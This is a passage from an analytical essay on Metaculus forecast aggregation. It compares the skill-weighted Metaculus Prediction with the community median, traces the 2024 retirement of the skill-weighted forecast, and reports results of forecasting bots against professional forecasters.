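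Late resolutions are a wider problem for this evidence. Someone who had written many of the site's AI questions told Dillon of a plan to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but a year and a half later that had not happened. Forty more questions could easily have changed the result, since Dillon had only 64. In 2023, Metaculus said that too few new questions had resolved to tell whether Dillon's conclusions still held.

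The community median may have erred in both directions on the AGI questions. Its January 2026 date for the weakly general system has passed with the question still open, so that median was too early. A well-calibrated median should be too early half the time, so one miss is only weak evidence of poor calibration. The 2050 median from early 2020 will be far too late if the current median of September 2027 is roughly right. Without the Metaculus Prediction's dates from the same periods, we can't tell whether weighting users by track record would have reduced either error.

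## Accuracy on all questions, the 2024 retirement and what followed

### The 24% claim

According to a forum post, the Metaculus Prediction beat the community median by 24% on binary questions and 9% on continuous ones between 2015 and 2021. A reader checked the scores and could not get a figure close to 24%. Over all years, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.116 at resolution, against 0.121 for the community, a lead of about 4%.

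The reader also thought the early questions should be left out, because Metaculus didn't introduce the algorithm until June 2017. Counting only questions from July 2018 onward reversed the result for binary questions.

| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, all years, at resolution (Brier, lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Binary, all years, all times (Brier) | 0.153 | 0.146 |
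| Binary, since July 2018, at resolution (Brier) | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| Binary, since July 2018, all times (Brier) | 0.147 | 0.156 |
| Continuous, all years, all times (log score, higher is better) | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| Continuous, since July 2018, all times (log score) | 1.73 | 1.79 |

The community also led on binary log scores after July 2018. On continuous questions the Metaculus Prediction kept a small lead, typically giving about 6% more probability density to the right answer.

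The Metaculus Prediction's all-years lead on binary questions must therefore come from before July 2018. If a third of the questions dated from then, it would have been ahead by about 0.017 on those, more than three times its overall lead. Some of those forecasts were for questions older than the algorithm.

The person who had made the 24% claim then traced the disagreement to the "Metaculus postdiction", the source of the figure. This was a version of the forecast that Metaculus recomputed using data from all other questions, including ones that resolved later. A user who proved to be an excellent forecaster in 2020 could therefore get extra weight on a question from 2017, before anyone knew how good they were. The postdiction is useful for testing an algorithm, but nobody could have consulted it when the question was open.

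The postdiction's average log score on 885 binary questions was 0.519, 24% higher than the community's 0.419. That percentage means very little because it depends on the baseline from which the scores were measured. Metaculus must have used a baseline, such as a 50% forecast, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The gap of 0.1 means that the postdiction typically gave the actual outcome 7% to 11% more probability than the community did, depending on which logarithm Metaculus used. The same calculation gives about 1% for the real Metaculus Prediction.

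### The reverse of the AI pattern

Metaculus claims little advantage for the Metaculus Prediction over the community on binary questions. For those that resolved in 2021, it reports Brier scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the community.

After July 2018, the community median was slightly more accurate than the Metaculus Prediction on binary questions overall and slightly less accurate on continuous ones. On AI questions, the order was reversed for both types. Anyone who used the site-wide record on continuous questions to choose a forecast for AGI dates would have chosen the Metaculus Prediction, which did worse than the community median on continuous AI questions.

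The site-wide binary result isn't settled either. In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* again put the Metaculus Prediction ahead over all questions and all times, at 0.122 against 0.127. That average includes the early years, but they can't easily explain all of the lead. The lead was 0.007 in the reader's earlier all-years figures, so if the number of resolved questions had grown by more than 40% since then, the Metaculus Prediction must have been ahead on the newer ones too.

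A Metaculus employee studied 1,033 binary questions, each with at least 50 forecasters, and also found the Metaculus Prediction more accurate than the community in most comparisons. Its advantage seemed smaller on questions with more forecasters, though only 27 questions had 600 or more.

All of these differences are a few thousandths of a Brier point, and their sign depends on which years are included and when the forecasts are scored. Overall, the two forecasts seem about equally accurate on binary questions. The leads on AI questions were bigger, but they came from far fewer questions.

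### Testing simpler formulas

If the Metaculus Prediction did have an edge, it might have come from the weights, the extremising or the way the model pooled forecasts. A forum user called Simon compared it with four simple ways of pooling, on about 850 resolved binary questions. The typical question had 78 forecasters. From best to worst, the ranking was:

1. the Metaculus Prediction
2. the geometric mean of the probabilities (multiply all *n* of them and take the *n*th root)
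3. the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds
4. the median
5. the ordinary mean

For the five forecasts used in earlier examples (10%, 60%, 30%, 40% and 20%), the four simple methods with equal weights give 27%, 29%, 30% and 32%, listed from most to least accurate. The more accurate methods give lower answers here, which probably improves their accuracy because Metaculus users tend to overestimate the chance of a Yes.

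Simon had included the geometric mean of probabilities partly to correct that bias. It isn't a coherent way to combine probabilities, because the result depends on the question's wording. In the example, it gives 27% for Yes but 66% for No when applied to the probabilities of No, and the two add up to only 93%.

Simon concluded that the weights matter more than the pooling formula, and that weighting people by quality beats weighting them by recency, which beats equal weights. The first conclusion is hard to establish from this test because the Metaculus Prediction was the only method that used track records, and it also extremised. Either the track records or the extremising could have put it first.

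A similar test on 856 questions makes the Metaculus Prediction's advantage look small. The geometric mean of odds, weighted by recency but not by track record, scored 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the weighted median. The Metaculus Prediction's all-years score at resolution was also 0.116. The two sets of questions may not match exactly, but the simple formula apparently did almost as well as the secret one.

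### Why the lead may have disappeared

Simon noted that the Metaculus Prediction no longer ranked first on more recent questions. This was probably because the community's forecasts had improved. Metaculus measured the community as 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards, which left little for extremising to correct. Simon guessed that forecasters had become more skilled, or that larger crowds had improved the combined forecast.

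The explanation fits the near-tie in 2021. It fits the July 2018 cutoff less well, because questions from the following year and a half should still have benefited. Metaculus also said it kept refining the model, so the extremising may have changed along with the crowd.

An extremised average had performed slightly worse than the other methods in Simon's test. Jaime Sevilla, who had recommended extremising, thought it could still help, and the forecasting researcher Eric Neyman suggested a smaller extremising factor. Sevilla reran the test on recent binary questions with a factor of 1.5, and the extremised average performed best. It also performed best on the last 330 questions.

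Simon objected that Sevilla had chosen the factor in hindsight, and advised against extremising the community's future forecasts. Sevilla shared some of the doubt, but had tried only two factors and expected a crowd's confidence to change gradually. If it does, a fairer rule would be to find the factor that would have worked best on the last 100 questions and apply it to the next ones. Sevilla gave this rule about a 70% chance of beating the plain average over the next 100 questions.

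Simon tried the rule on past data. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremised average won so narrowly that the methods were practically indistinguishable, and Simon offered to bet against the 70%. This test is better evidence than either of the fixed-factor tests, because the rule uses only results available at the time. It suggests that extremising a crowd as well calibrated as Metaculus's makes hardly any difference on binary questions.

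Other outsiders did beat the Metaculus Prediction, at least on past questions. Metaculus' *The Million Prediction Hackathon Winners* lists projects built on the site's data. Peter Wildeford's entry, which averaged the log-odds and extremised only certain forecasts, outperformed the official algorithm. Vasily Artyukhov's entry extremised the Community Prediction more when many forecasts arrived close together, which helped somewhat. The objection about hindsight applies here too, since both entrants worked with questions whose answers were known.

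### The retirement

Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, shortly after rebuilding its website and releasing the code. Sylvain (2024) announced the new site on 7 October in *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source*.

Shortly before the launch, a staff member, christian, told programmers in *Updates to Metaculus API* how the site's data would change. The notice lists dozens of fields that Metaculus was removing, but it keeps the Metaculus Prediction, giving it a new place alongside the Community Prediction, which it renames "recency_weighted". Metaculus may therefore have decided to retire the forecast only in the last few weeks before the launch.

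Metaculus doesn't appear to have given a reason for the retirement. The closest thing to one is in *Predictions as Public Works Project*, a staff post from around the time of the rewrite. Chevalier wrote there that the new site had cut or simplified "some less-used features", and that Metaculus planned a new aggregation method that would be simple, legible, accurate and robust to manipulation. The Metaculus Prediction was neither simple nor legible, and most users couldn't see it while a question was open. Those would be reasonable grounds for dropping it, especially when its accuracy was so close to that of a median anyone can understand. But this explanation is a guess, because Chevalier doesn't mention the Metaculus Prediction by name and still counts "giving more weight to better forecasters" among the site's aggregation methods.

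The Aggregation Explorer still holds the old record. A third-party guide to the site's data, skills.sh, lists four aggregation methods that programmers can request: "recency_weighted" (the default), "unweighted", "metaculus_prediction" and "single_aggregation". The third is the retired skill-weighted method. The fourth might be the method Chevalier promised, but its name doesn't show whether it uses track records.

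### What Metaculus does now

The recency-weighted median is now the forecast that Metaculus presents to the public. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, an introduction to the site, promotes the Community Prediction and its record against individual forecasters. In an annual contest run with the blog Astral Codex Ten, which has thousands of entrants, the Community Prediction finished in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. These results show that the median beats nearly all individuals, but not whether a skill-weighted forecast would have done better.

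Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default, so it still combines forecasts made by people, some of whom now consult AI models.

Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically. Users get an email reminder and can change the time limit for withdrawal in their settings. A withdrawn forecast stops earning a score and no longer counts toward the median, but the median's earlier values don't change. Metaculus posted an update to this rule on its *News* page on 18 June 2025. The post has 70 comments, more than any other listed there between February and October that year.

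In an example from Metaculus, three forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% have a median of 60%. When the middle forecaster withdraws, the median falls to 50%, halfway between the other two, although nobody has become more pessimistic. One withdrawal has very little effect on a question with many forecasts, but many withdrawals make the median easier to move. By the site's rule of thumb, it takes about 20 new forecasts to substantially change the median of 400, but only about 10 if 300 of the 400 lapse.

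### Choosing better forecasters

For some projects, Metaculus still uses track records to hire forecasters rather than to weight their forecasts. Its Pro Forecasters need at least a year of experience and forecasts on at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects. Metaculus ranks candidates on their accuracy and the quality of their comments, and their performance against other users counts most.

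Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of Pros with a team of the best bots on questions whose answers were not yet known. It uses a "peer score" taken at a single moment. On a binary question with two competitors, this is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Quarter | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
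|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

A score of −20 means that, on a binary question, the bots typically gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the Pros did. The intervals are wide, so the changes from quarter to quarter may be noise. Metaculus headlined the second result "Bots Are Closing The Gap" and, four months later, the third "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots".

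By May 2026, the best individual models were close to the Community Prediction on Metaculus' leaderboard and about 16 points behind the Pros, so the Pros must have been well ahead of the crowd too. This seems to contradict the employee's study, in which the 5 to 30 users with the best reputations usually did worse than the whole community. But those users were volunteers who might forecast once and not come back for months, and the study scored them over each question's whole life. Pros are paid to work on a given question and scored at a set moment, so stale forecasts hurt them less. The reputation score was also a doubtful measure of skill because it penalized users for joining late.

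The employee's study is therefore weak evidence against choosing skilled people, and better evidence that picking people from a leaderboard without getting them to do any extra work achieves little. The Metaculus Prediction had the same limitation, since it could give good forecasters more weight but couldn't make them update their forecasts.

Bots are improving, and a straight-line projection by Metaculus has simple bots overtaking the Pros around June 2027. The projection assumes that bots improve steadily and that the Pros don't improve at all, even though the Pros can use AI models themselves. In spring 2026, a bot finished 33rd of 1,130 in the Metaculus Cup, the site's general tournament. However, many entrants forecast on only a few questions. Among the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, a little below the middle.

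### Recalibrating the bots

Recalibration has worked better on bots than it did on the Metaculus crowd. The usual method, Platt scaling, multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and adds another, both fitted to past results. It can make forecasts more extreme, make them less extreme, or correct a bias towards Yes. Applied to the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, it improved their Brier score on binary questions by 0.016, about three times the Metaculus Prediction's lead over the community median across all years.

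It can also create an unfair comparison. Phan and colleagues tested an AI system on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. It scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after, while the human crowd scored 0.0952. The system beat the crowd only after this correction, which the researchers hadn't applied to the crowd's forecasts. The test may also have had a form of the postdiction's problem, because the system searched for news articles and could have found some from after the forecast date. A later informal test on different questions didn't reproduce the result.

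Makers of successful bots often do the opposite of extremising. In a survey of 39 entrants in the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prizewinners capped their bots' forecasts at a minimum and maximum probability, and those winners tended to score higher, though the survey doesn't establish that the caps were the cause. Caps make sense under a log score because a bot that misreads a question and answers 99% can lose a season's gains, while lowering a correct 99% to 95% reduces its score very little.
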